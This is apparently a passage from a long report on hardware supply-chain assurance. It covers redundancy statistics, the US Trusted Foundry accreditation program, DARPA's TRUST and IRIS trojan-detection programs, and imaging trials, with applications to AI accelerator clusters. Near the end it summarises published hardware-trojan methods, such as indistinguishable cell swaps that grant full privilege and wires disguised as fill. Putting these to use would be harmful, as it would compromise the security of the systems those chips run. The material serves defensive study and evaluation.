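Even a perfect record would fall far short of confirming the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 46,000 hours without a failure give 99% confidence that the average time between failures is at least 10,000 hours. By the same rule, 28 million hours without a failure would support an average of at least 6 million hours, and the target is more than 160 times longer. The probability of two programs failing together is even harder to measure, because both are so reliable. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental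 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at these levels of reliability.

There is also no suitable comparison, because no manufacturer has flown two fleets that differ only in whether their computers are dissimilar. The 777 uses one program and Airbus uses several, but the airplanes also differ in their sensors, control laws, backup systems and development methods. Any of these could explain a difference in their safety records.

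Disagreements between computers in service would be more direct evidence, because each could be a case in which a second design prevented an accident. But companies publish little about them. Littlewood and colleagues add that a disagreement may come from a passing hardware fault, which identical computers would also have caught, or from slight differences between two correctly working programs. The best public evidence for dissimilarity is still the two Airbus incidents in which one family of computers stopped and another remained available. Both had hardware causes, so they support using different hardware more than they support writing separate programs.

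Littlewood and colleagues still consider dissimilarity reasonable as insurance, because software projects vary in quality and a manufacturer can't be sure in advance that its only program will be good. The AI trial by Ron and colleagues supports this argument, since voting was most useful against a single very poor program.

### When someone chooses the input

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, with each kind occurring at a fixed rate. Their formula averages over all inputs, so a very rare input adds very little to the result. An attacker who can influence the input has no reason to choose at random, and the risk then depends on the worst input the attacker can find rather than on the average.

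In the two-class example, two programs written with the same method both fail on 103 in a million random inputs. If an attacker always picks hard inputs, both fail on about 10,200 in a million, or 1%. Two programs written with different methods both fail on 3 in a million random inputs, and on about 100 in a million if the attacker picks inputs that are hard for one of them. Using different methods therefore still reduces joint failures when an attacker chooses the inputs.

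These figures also assume that the attacker knows only which inputs are generally difficult. Someone with copies of the two programs could search for an input that makes both fail. The Virginia program and the Irvine program that shared 323 failures would fail together on about one in 3,100 random inputs, but an attacker who knew one of those 323 inputs could use it to make both fail every time.

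An attacker who plants a trojan doesn't need to search for an input that causes a failure, because they choose that input themselves. If they can alter two different chip designs, they can give both the same trigger, so the two trojans are not independent, however different the chips are. The model can't be used to estimate how likely this is, because it describes mistakes by teams that are trying to get the right answer and assumes that their choices are independent on any given input.

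## The Trusted Foundry program: accrediting chip makers

Voting and comparison limit the harm that a bad chip can do inside a system. In 2004 the US Department of Defense started the Trusted Foundry program to keep bad chips out of its most sensitive systems. It bought custom chips from a foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to its customers' designs. People with security clearances handled the chips there under controlled conditions.

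The department trusts a chip because it has vetted the people who handled it and has records of what happened to it at each step. These controls are meant to keep an attacker from planting a trojan, so the approach doesn't depend on anyone finding one.

### From a government plant to IBM

In the 1990s the military got its classified chips mainly from dedicated plants, such as those of the National Security Agency (NSA) and Sandia National Laboratories. By the early 2000s the NSA plant could no longer meet this need. According to the Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by independent advisers to the Secretary of Defense, keeping the plant near the state of the art would have cost too much.

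On October 10, 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz set out a strategy for trusted chips. It had five goals: identifying facilities, identifying products, finding near-term solutions, supporting research and keeping the commercial chip industry healthy. The near-term solution was a ten-year contract that made IBM the Defense Department's only provider of secure foundry services (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*).

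The government paid IBM in advance for a fixed amount of access each year, and lost whatever it didn't use. IBM employees who needed to protect the product held clearances up to the Secret level, though more automated plants needed fewer cleared employees. IBM had to give two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process so that military customers could place a final order.

Chip makers label each generation of manufacturing process with a size in nanometers, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. When the program began, IBM's most advanced process was 90 nanometers, which was the leading edge, so the military could buy trusted chips about as advanced as anyone's.

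### The warning of 2005

The Defense Science Board task force supported the program but considered it a stopgap. It saw no good alternative to secure manufacturing, because neither electrical tests nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a malicious change in a finished chip. (DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later tried to improve such tests in its TRUST program.) But the task force doubted that the military bought enough chips to keep a leading-edge plant working with it for long.

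The military's share of the chip market had fallen from 7% in the 1970s to between 1% and 2%. The task force cited a very rough estimate that military demand might be $3.6 billion or more in 2004, in a world market of $214 billion. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), the custom chips the program was meant for, made up perhaps $300 million to $400 million of that, and the task force thought even this was probably too high. A new leading-edge plant cost about $3 billion, so even if one plant had made every custom military chip, a year's orders would have equaled only about a tenth of its construction cost.

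Small orders also cost more per chip because a foundry needs a set of masks, the patterned plates used to project the circuit onto silicon, however few chips it prints. A set for a 90-nanometer chip cost more than $1 million. That adds about $1 per chip for a million phones and about $1,000 per chip for a thousand missiles.

The task force concluded that trusted foundries were not a realistic long-term answer. It wanted the Pentagon to develop cheaper ways of making small batches of chips, and it wanted the government to do more to keep leading-edge factories in the United States. One member, Thomas Hartwick, agreed that the military needed a trusted foundry but dissented on aid to the industry. He argued that chip companies were healthy and very profitable, and that restructuring their business wasn't the Pentagon's job.

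Relying on one plant was also the opposite of dissimilar redundancy. The task force worried mainly about losing the supply, but a cleared insider at IBM could also have altered a process and affected chips for many weapons at once. The military would have had no second maker's version to compare them with.

### What accreditation requires

The program at first protected only fabrication, the steps inside the foundry. The task force considered design and mask making very high risk as well, because the people who do that work have direct access to the chip's design files. By 2007 the department had extended the program to other kinds of company. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency that also supplies obsolete chips, now accredits suppliers for each of the main steps:

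1. **Design.** Engineers turn a specification into a circuit layout.
2. **Masks.** A mask maker turns the layout into plates.
3. **Fabrication.** A foundry prints the circuit on silicon wafers.
4. **Packaging.** A company cuts up the wafers and mounts each piece in a housing.
5. **Test.** Technicians check that the finished chips work.

DMEA also accredits brokers, which manage an order through every step, and companies that combine several customers' designs on one wafer to share its cost. It can accredit a supplier for some services and not others. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) listed the defense contractor General Dynamics for design and brokering, and a GlobalFoundries plant in Vermont for masks and fabrication, among other services.

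To accredit a supplier, DMEA assesses the integrity of its people and processes. Another agency grants the facility and personnel clearances that DMEA requests. The supplier must keep a chain of custody, a documented history of who acquired, moved, handled or disposed of each part. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), a presentation at a National Defense Industrial Association conference, says this includes logging materials and personnel and keeping the work in sight. DMEA reviews each accreditation every year.

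The presentation listed 83 accredited suppliers, including 16 foundries, and 193 accredited services in September 2023. It counted suppliers by code, and one company can have several codes, so the 83 entries belonged to 51 companies, four government organizations and three universities. A DMEA speaker at a National Academies workshop said there were 71 accredited suppliers in March 2016. Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* again reported 83 in September 2024.

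DMEA also sorts suppliers into categories. It has placed GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, in Category 1A, as Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries* reported.

Accreditation covers a supplier's own staff and facilities better than it covers the design tools and circuit blocks the supplier buys. A cleared engineer can still unknowingly introduce a trojan into a chip by using a compromised tool or circuit block.

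### The rule and its gap

In November 2012, the Department of Defense issued DoD Instruction 5200.44, which required programs to use accredited suppliers for chips that were custom-designed, custom-made or tailored for a military use. The rule applied to national security systems and other systems critical to military or intelligence missions.

That left out ordinary commercial chips. A participant at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) pointed out that commercial parts make up most of the microelectronics in mission-critical systems. The 2005 estimates put custom chips at only about a tenth of military spending on chips, a rough figure based on their share of the world market.

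In 2005 the Defense Science Board task force had published a draft contract clause that also exempted standard commercial parts. It argued that buying them carried less risk if the seller didn't know where they were going, since an attacker has trouble targeting a missile without knowing which of a million identical chips will end up in it. An attacker can get around this by altering the design all the chips share and adding a trigger that waits until one of them is in the right place. The task force accepted that anonymity might not be enough.

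The draft clause also exempted field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. Designers had strong financial reasons to choose them. In a Lockheed Martin comparison for one space system, engineering cost $1.5 million with FPGAs and $30 million with custom chips, although the FPGA version used 4,200 watts instead of 2,600. The task force warned that the more intricate designs of programmable chips make hidden changes harder to find.

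Even for custom chips, programs could avoid the rule. The rule applies only to the department's own offices, so officials have to write it into each contract to bind contractors. A workshop participant called lax enforcement by program offices one of the biggest problems. Blessing writes that the department often waived the requirement because of cost or schedule.

The current version is the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). If no accredited supplier is available for a custom chip, the head of the military department or agency buying it must now approve the purchase after considering the risks. Commercial parts remain exempt, so a military AI cluster built from standard accelerators would not need accredited suppliers for them, although the instruction's more general risk assessment requirements could still apply.

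### How the leading edge moved away

IBM decided in 2014 to leave chip manufacturing, and GlobalFoundries took over its plants in 2015. GlobalFoundries' main investor was Mubadala, owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates. The federal committee that reviews foreign investments approved the sale, and the Defense Department transferred IBM's contract to a US subsidiary of the new owner. Accreditation let the department control who worked on its chips but gave it little say in whether IBM stayed in the business.

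The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had already warned of this kind of problem in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015). The report said that rising manufacturing costs, globalized supply chains and market trends made future access to trusted microelectronics uncertain.

In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes smaller than 12 nanometers. That October, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) warned that the Defense Department could soon lose its only trusted source of state-of-the-art chips and had no plan to replace it. The next year GlobalFoundries agreed to sell its plant in East Fishkill, New York, a former IBM site, to the company now called onsemi. DMEA accredited the plant under its new owner in 2024, as I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry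 by Department of Defense* (2024) reported.

In September 2023 the department gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract worth $3.1 billion for chips at 12 nanometers and larger. That averages $310 million a year, close to the task force's estimate of the military's total demand for custom chips in 2004.

The table compares these processes with those used to make two generations of Nvidia accelerators. The sizes are marketing labels, and processes with the same label can differ between companies.

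| Process | Where companies have used or offered it |
|---|---|
| 90 nanometers | IBM's trusted foundry when the program began |
| 12 nanometers | GlobalFoundries under the 2023 contract, and Nvidia's V100 accelerator of 2017 |
| 4-nanometer class | Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators of 2024 |
| Intel 18A, about 2 nanometers | Intel's US plants |

The V100 has about 21 billion transistors, and a Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion. An AI company that insisted on the GlobalFoundries process would therefore be limited to roughly 2017 chip technology and would need far more chips and electricity for the same amount of training.

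Many military systems don't need chips made with the newest process. The Defense Science Board task force found that by the time a complex weapon goes into production, its chips are often mainstream or obsolete. A 12-nanometer plant could easily make processors as complex as those in the original 777's flight computers. It could also make a trusted checker for a cluster, if the checker were small enough.

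### The argument over accreditation

Accredited suppliers argue that prevention works better than inspection. At the 2023 conference, they said that secure handling before and during fabrication protects a chip's integrity, and that a security culture improves all of a supplier's work. They have a commercial interest in the program, and 12 of them have formed a group to represent it, but two of their arguments are strong regardless of their motives.

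The design of a missile's guidance chip needs to stay secret because an attacker who copies it can search it for weaknesses. Copying the design doesn't change the chip, so no test of the finished chip would reveal the theft. *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024) treats confidentiality as a separate need from the chip's integrity. Cleared workers and controlled buildings directly protect the design's confidentiality.

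The program's other concern is supply. A commercial foundry has little reason to make a few hundred chips, or to keep an old process running for an aircraft that will fly for decades. The NDIA presentation describes guaranteed access for orders of any size, including after a product's normal commercial life has ended.

Critics reply that the program has trouble attracting the companies it needs. Fortune (2024) cites a National Academies finding that participating firms often struggle to meet the Pentagon's requirements or earn a return on its orders. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that advises the government, lists the lack of technical progress at trusted foundries as one reason the Army has so few trusted suppliers. In the same report, IDA notes that the Pentagon defines leading-edge chips as 7 nanometers and below, which excludes everything GlobalFoundries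 makes.

Neither side has public evidence of how many attacks accreditation has prevented. If nobody reports a trojan in an accredited plant's chips, the controls may have worked, a trojan may have gone unnoticed, or nobody may have tried to plant one. The Defense Science Board studied the subject again, but the findings behind its *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* (2022) are classified.

Accreditation is easiest to justify for secret, custom chips that the military needs in small numbers. It offers much less to buyers of advanced commercial chips, because their makers have little need for the military's business.

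### Judging chips by evidence

Another Defense Science Board task force decided that owning a foundry would be too expensive for the department. According to Circuits Assembly, the task force recommended that the Pentagon find a way to use state-of-the-art commercial foundries without relying only on trust. Slides at a 2022 NDIA event described the resulting policy of using trusted suppliers when available and other methods when necessary. One of these other methods was "quantifiable assurance", which means building confidence in a chip from measurements and other data about it.

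The amount of evidence depends on what could go wrong. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* (2022) covers both custom chips and FPGAs, and sets out a process with three levels of assurance:

1. Officials judge how badly the country would suffer if the whole system failed or an adversary subverted it.
2. They judge how much the system depends on the chip, which together with the first judgment gives the level of assurance.
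3. They consult a guide to the threats at that level and choose countermeasures.
4. They write the countermeasures into the program's protection plan.

The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (DoD Instruction 5200.50, June 2025) lets military organizations use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or another risk-based method that the organization's head approves. The evidence can include test results, the chip's security features, precautions against counterfeits and the handling of circuit blocks from other companies. Use of an accredited supplier also counts as evidence. For custom chips, organizations must still use accredited suppliers when available.

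This gives the department a way to judge chips from plants it will never control, but it relies more on tests that the 2005 task force considered unreliable. A participant in the 2016 workshop was troubled by an apparent shift from trusted hardware toward trusted software, and argued that software can be made more assured but not necessarily trusted. Blessing adds that the department has published no performance measures for the use of trusted chips, and that the heads of its organizations can still waive requirements.

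In August 2026 the NSA published two reports on custom chips. The first catalogs threats in 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The second gives countermeasures for the lowest of three levels, which applies when a failure would meaningfully reduce a government capability but leave essential ones intact. Rambus, which sells chip security technology, explains that programs must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. The NSA recommends extra checks if any step happens outside the accredited process.

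Rambus also notes that the guidance mainly covers packages that contain a single silicon die. A Blackwell accelerator combines two large processor dies with stacks of memory, so even a custom accelerator built this way would fall outside the guidance's main scope.

Spending has grown along with the new approach. The Department of Defense planned to spend $30 million on the Trusted Foundry program in fiscal year 2005, about 1% of the price of a new plant, and the program still cost about $27 million to $35 million a year in the mid-2010s. HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics*, a page that tracks federal spending, shows a newer and broader budget line that rose from $147 million in 2018 to $688 million in 2024, then fell to $537 million in 2025. The department requested $512 million for 2026. Only part of this money pays for checking chips, because the line also funds advanced packaging,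 radiation-resistant chips and access to foundries.

### Secure Enclave

For leading-edge manufacturing, the department turned to Intel. In 2021 the department started RAMP-C, a program to develop advanced chip manufacturing in the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that the program paid Nvidia and other companies to run test chips on Intel's 18A process. Intel (2026) announced in July 2026 that it had completed RAMP-C, with validated prototypes.

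The next stage is Secure Enclave, a program meant to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for the government. Intel (2024) received an award of up to $3 billion for it. According to Fortune, the Pentagon had planned to pay for most of the program but withdrew. Congress then required the money to come from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes domestic chip making, and Intel's commercial grant under the same law shrank from a proposed $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion.

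Secure Enclave could end the military's reliance on 12-nanometer chips, and Intel's 18A process is advanced enough for AI accelerators. But AI companies won't necessarily have their accelerators made at Intel. Intel and Nvidia have agreed to develop other kinds of processor, but the agreement doesn't commit Nvidia to having Intel make any chips.

The arrangement also repeats the risk the department took with IBM. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel's foundry business lost $2.1 billion, and only 5% of its $5.8 billion in revenue came from outside customers. At that rate, the entire Secure Enclave award would cover a little over four months of losses. Blessing considers the Pentagon unprepared for decisions Intel may make for commercial reasons, and urges it to plan for Intel possibly phasing out 18A.

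## DARPA's TRUST program: testing whether a chip was altered

In 2007, DARPA signed the first contracts for TRUST in Integrated Circuits, a program that took the opposite approach from accreditation. Its contractors assumed that someone untrustworthy had already had access to a chip, and tried to determine from the chip itself whether that person had altered it. Two years earlier, the Defense Science Board task force had concluded that no test could do this reliably.

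### An adversary who already has access

Collins (2007), in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, assumed that the attacker was a country with a modern chip industry and the talent, staff and patience to do the United States serious harm. Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, assumed that such an attacker could change a chip and asked only whether the change could be detected. They gave no weight to a maker's clean record, because an attacker may leave many chips alone and wait for one worth the risk of exposure, so each new design has to pass its own test.

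Testing whether a chip was altered requires something trusted to compare it with. TRUST used the last version of the design before it passed to an untrusted party. *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) divides the program into three tasks, depending on where that handover happened.

In the foundry task, the customer trusted the layout file but not the factory that made the chip from it. In the design task, the customer trusted only the specification, because the layout had passed through commercial design tools and included circuit blocks from other companies. Contractors had to show that the layout did everything in the specification and nothing else. Ordinary design tools check for the required functions but generally not for extra ones. Collins thought this might be the hardest task. The tools contained many millions of lines of code, changed constantly and sometimes had to connect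 to their vendor to work. One of Collins's suggestions was to run tools from different vendors and compare the results, which applies dissimilar redundancy to chip design much as Boeing applied it to compilers.

The remaining task concerned FPGAs, which a customer configures by loading a file called a bitstream. The companies that sell FPGAs don't fully document the format, so customers couldn't easily check what a bitstream contained. Luna Innovations, a contractor on this task, wrote software that turns a bitstream back into a readable list of components and connections, then compares that list with the designer's original code. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs*, written from inside the company by Graf, Harper and Lerner, says the comparison gives a mathematical guarantee of whether the bitstream matches the source. The guarantee covers only the design loaded into the FPGA. A trojan in the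 FPGA's own silicon is a foundry or design problem, like a trojan in any other chip.

DARPA also set up three teams to test the contractors' methods. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, the group that plays the attacker. The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California (USC) produced the test chips and design files, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Wilt and colleagues worked, defined the scores. These chips and files were a large part of the expense. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*, the USC contract was worth $13 million over several years, while Raytheon, which led the main group of contractors, received $11.9 million for the first phase.

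### Why any change counted

DARPA's *TRUST* page explains that earlier work searched for trojans, while this program searched for any change to the chip. A tester who searches for trojans has to guess what they look like, and a capable attacker can design one that doesn't fit the guess. To find changes, the tester needs only a trusted design and a good way to compare the chip with it, not a theory about the attacker's methods.

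Because the program looked for changes, its metrics team could also score the contractors by counting how many altered transistors a method found and how many unaltered ones it wrongly flagged. Collins illustrated this in 2007 with a chip of a million transistors, in which an attacker has altered two of the 2,048 transistors in an adder circuit.

| Test | Altered transistors flagged | Sound transistors flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
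|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the adder and see whether it works | 2 of 2 | 2,046 | 100% | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Examine individual transistors | 1 of 2 | 4 | 50% | 4 in a million |

If the tester happens to try an input that exposes the fault, running the adder is enough to decide to throw the chip away, but it doesn't show where the fault is. *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program* (Tatum, 2015), an Air Force master's thesis, points out that finding the altered transistors helps analysts work out how and at what stage of the supply chain the attacker operated.

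### Checking a foundry's work

The foundry task combined reverse engineering with a comparison of files:

1. Technicians take one finished chip and strip it down layer by layer, for example with a beam of ions. Chips of the time had nine or more layers.
2. They photograph each layer with an electron microscope.
3. Software traces the shapes in the images and works out where the transistors are and how the wires connect them. The result is a netlist, a list of components and connections.
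4. The software compares this with the layout file that the customer sent to the foundry.
5. Analysts set aside the changes that foundries routinely make. Foundries add patches of unused metal, called fill, and cut holes in wide wires, called cheese, because both help each layer polish flat.
6. The analysts investigate whatever differences remain.

An attacker who knows which differences the software ignores as harmless can try to disguise a wire as fill. The software therefore has to account for what fill can and can't do. For example, fill can't carry a signal between two transistors.

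Contractors could strip only one chip, so they also needed a way to examine others without destroying them. A group that included Stanford University, Argonne National Laboratory and the X-ray microscope maker Xradia worked on using X-rays to build three-dimensional images of a chip.

### The goals and how to pass them

For Phase I, DARPA set a test size of 100,000 transistors and a limit of 480 hours of human and machine time. Contractors had to detect 90% of altered transistors in the foundry and FPGA tasks and 80% in the design task, with no more than one false alarm per thousand transistors. Tatum gives figures for all three phases:

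| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered transistors detected | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| False alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Transistors examined | 100,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| Time allowed | 480 hours | 240 hours | 120 hours |

These numbers are almost certainly goals, although Tatum introduces them as results for the adder example. The Phase I column matches the targets that Wilt and colleagues published for the design task before that phase ended.

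The required speed rose 2,000-fold between Phases I and III, from about 208 transistors an hour to about 417,000. The permitted number of false alarms on a test chip was about 100 in the first two phases and 50 in the last, so analysts would not have had many more alarms to investigate as the chips grew.

A contractor couldn't pass simply by scoring one false alarm per thousand on a single test, because a slightly worse method might reach that score by luck. Wilt and colleagues wanted 90% confidence that the true rate was low enough. For a method that raises n false alarms among N sound transistors, they set the upper limit on its true false-alarm rate at the 90th percentile of this probability distribution:

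Beta(n + 1, N − n + 1)

With 100,000 transistors, a method whose true false-alarm rate was one in a thousand would raise 100 false alarms on average, and 87 or fewer about one time in ten. Wilt and colleagues therefore allowed up to 87.

If the method raised no false alarms, a much smaller chip would be enough for the test. A method with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand has about a 10% chance of examining 2,302 sound transistors without a false alarm, so a clean result on that many gives 90% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. This assumes that the method tests each transistor separately. If it can only detect that something is wrong somewhere in a group, each group counts as one trial, and on a chip of 100,000 transistors the groups have to be smaller than 43. A test that gives a single result for a whole chip, such as a measurement of its power consumption, would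 have to pass about 2,300 sound chips in a row.

Similar reasoning determined how many transistors the red team had to alter. If a method detects m of M altered transistors, the lower limit on its true detection rate is the 10th percentile of Beta(m + 1, M − m + 1). To show a 90% detection rate with 90% confidence, a test needed at least 21 altered transistors, and with only 21 the method had to find them all. A method that catches exactly 90% would find 21 out of 21 about 11% of the time, which alone would give about 89% confidence. The formula also treats every possible detection rate as equally likely before the test, which raises the confidence to just over 90%. Finding 20 out of 20 would have fallen just short. With 1,000 altered transistors, a contractor could miss 87 and still pass.

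These calculations assume that the chance of detecting each altered transistor is independent of the others, which may not be true. If all 21 belong to one trojan in one corner of the chip, a smudge on an image could hide them all. Wilt and colleagues also warned against assuming independence when combining detection methods, because two methods may tend to miss the same changes.

The score also depends on which changes the red team thinks to make. A method that finds 90% of the red team's changes may find a smaller share of those made by an attacker who has studied the method and chosen changes it is likely to miss.

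### The same test on an AI accelerator

A Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion transistors, about two million times as many as a Phase I test chip. At one false alarm per thousand transistors, the test would wrongly flag 208 million. An analyst who took a minute to dismiss each one and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,700 years. The Phase III rate of one in a million would reduce the false alarms to 208,000, which the same analyst could dismiss in less than two years.

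Examining the chip's 208 billion transistors at the Phase III speed would take about 57 years of combined human and machine time, longer than clearing the alarms. Newer equipment is faster, and a company could run many machines at once, so these figures describe DARPA's goals at the time more than what is possible now. But they show that an accelerator needs a far lower false-alarm rate than DARPA ever asked for.

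Most buyers of accelerators also lack the trusted design. Nvidia has the layout files for its chips and could use them to check its foundry's work. An AI company that buys those chips has nothing to compare them with unless Nvidia shares the files, and even then the comparison would show only whether the foundry had followed Nvidia's design. A company that designs its own accelerators is in a better position, although it may still rely on circuit blocks and tools from others.

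### Sampling a shipment

Stripping a chip destroys it, so the tested chips can't be installed in a missile or a data center. How well the results apply to the installed chips depends on how many of them the attacker altered.

Suppose an AI company buys 100,000 accelerators and has a destructive test that never misses an altered chip. If an attacker changed the masks used to print every chip, testing one chip would reveal the change. If the attacker altered 1,000 of the chips, the company would have to destroy about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the attacker altered only 10, the company would have to destroy about 26,000.

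Altering only some of the chips generally requires a second set of masks or a chance to swap chips later, for instance during packaging. Even so, Collins listed "determining if all the chips on a single wafer are identical" among the program's main technical challenges.

Sampling works best when a trojan is in every chip, because any chip the company strips will contain it. Voting among identical chips fails in that case. If only a few chips are altered, sampling will probably miss them, but running the same calculation on an altered chip and an unaltered one may expose the trojan by producing different results. A company that used both methods would force an attacker to get past two different checks.

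A non-destructive test would avoid the problem, because a buyer could examine every chip and still use it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that X-ray methods detailed enough for this test still need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and that infrared imaging of intact chips doesn't show enough detail.

### What DARPA published

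DARPA's public material on TRUST gives the program's goals but not the contractors' test scores. The program page and the papers by Collins and by Wilt and colleagues don't report how many altered transistors the contractors found, how many false alarms they raised or what the red team's trojans looked like. The two papers date from the first phase, but Tatum's thesis, written four years after the last phase was scheduled to end, doesn't give the scores either.

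The contracts offer some indirect evidence of the program's results. The milestones were "go/no-go" tests, and Defense Industry Daily lists awards to Raytheon of $10.7 million for Phase II in December 2008 and the same amount for Phase III in February 2010. DARPA was evidently satisfied enough to continue. The awards don't show that every contractor met every goal, and they don't show how Phase III went, because there was no later phase to qualify for.

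Tatum looked for weaknesses in the approach by using commercial software to match small circuits. One experiment joined two inverters, gates that turn a 1 into a 0, with wires of normal size, extra width, extra length or both. Matching compares which components connect to which, so it doesn't reliably catch a change in a wire's dimensions. Tatum concluded that the TRUST tools had the same weakness and also missed parasitic capacitance, the unwanted storage of charge in and between wires. Changed wire dimensions and parasitic capacitance can each slow a signal enough to make a chip fail. A foundry could therefore weaken a chip without adding, removing or reconnecting anything. However, Tatum tested only simple circuits, and an attempt with a full processor design ended in software errors.

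### IRIS and later programs

TRUST required a trusted design, which the military doesn't have for most of the chips it buys. In September 2010 DARPA invited proposals for a successor, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS). According to USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011), IRIS aimed to work out what a chip does from the chip itself, and so determine whether anyone had maliciously modified it. It also aimed to estimate how long the chip would last, since an attacker might deliberately shorten its life. The USC team that had made the test articles for TRUST was to deliver about ten new ones in three years.

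Working out what an unfamiliar chip does is much harder than comparing two descriptions of the same circuit. After extracting a netlist, an analyst must work out which of its millions of unlabeled gates form an adder, a counter or a block of memory. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, a journal paper available from SRI International, presents algorithms that do this automatically. They identified the function of between 45% and 93% of the gates in each test circuit. Even in the best case, 7% of the gates remained unidentified, and a trojan can be far smaller than that.

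IRIS produced equipment the military could use. In 2014 DARPA announced that SRI, an IRIS contractor, had supplied an advanced scanning optical microscope to a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, to identify counterfeit parts. That is a different problem from finding a few altered transistors in a genuine part. A grant record from the Arizona Board of Regents shows DARPA was still funding a third phase of IRIS in 2018.

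Later programs took several approaches. The USC Information Sciences Institute lists a DARPA project on three-dimensional X-ray inspection and another in which one team built benchmark trojans to measure what defenders could find. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, funded work on splitting a chip's manufacture between factories. DARPA also began to focus on designing chips with built-in defenses. AIwire's *DARPA Moves to Secure Chip Designs* (2020) reported that the agency had chosen teams led by Synopsys, a maker of chip design tools, and the defense contractor Northrop Grumman to automate this work.

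### A public trial on four chips

The best public evidence on imaging comes from a German trial that Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023 in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. The trial used four chips that Moos had designed during doctoral research, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. Because the chips already existed, the red team couldn't put trojans in them. It instead changed each chip's design file in ten places, and the blue team had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

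Engineers build most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do something simple, such as combining two signals. The blue team ground and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip until the cells were visible, then took several thousand images with an electron microscope. Software lined up the images with the design file, cropped out every cell and compared it with a reference image of the cell specified for that position.

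| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | About 34 hours | About 23 hours | About 53 hours | About 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Since a cell contains several transistors, this rate was well within DARPA's Phase I limit. But on the 28-nanometer chip, only seven of the 367 flagged cells were real changes. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says that a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells on that chip, and that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve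 the results.

The imaged area of the 28-nanometer chip was slightly less than one square millimeter. A large accelerator die measures about 800 square millimeters, so one microscope working at the same rate would need almost three and a half years to image it. An accelerator's features are also much finer than 28 nanometers, so the images would have to be sharper and would probably take longer.

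The trial used realistic images but did not simulate a determined attacker. The red team placed its changes at random, and none of them had to do anything useful. An attacker would choose a replacement that changed the chip's behavior and looked as much like the original as possible.

### Different cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues looked for such replacements in the same images. They also wanted to know why the 28-nanometer chip had been the hardest. The images might have been poor, in which case better microscopes would help, or the cells themselves might have looked alike.

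They focused on vias, the vertical metal connections that show up from the back as bright spots. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 images and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They then scored every pair of cells with the same width but different functions by the share of vias that matched.

Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart, but five pairs on the 28-nanometer chip had identical via patterns, as did one pair each on the 90- and 40-nanometer chips. On the 65-nanometer chip, the closest pair had a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1. Most of the closest matches were opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Swapping one for the other flips the output without moving any wires. Sharper pictures from the back of the chip won't remove this resemblance, because it comes from the cells' design.

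A few such swaps can do serious harm. Dorschel and colleagues laid out a small processor called Ibex and altered the circuit that checks whether a program may use protected functions. Two swaps in a 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer one, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read secret keys or bypass the checks on the software that starts the machine. They tested this only in simulation. The trojan is always on, so someone would notice as soon as a program did something it shouldn't. A trigger would hide it better but would require many more swaps.

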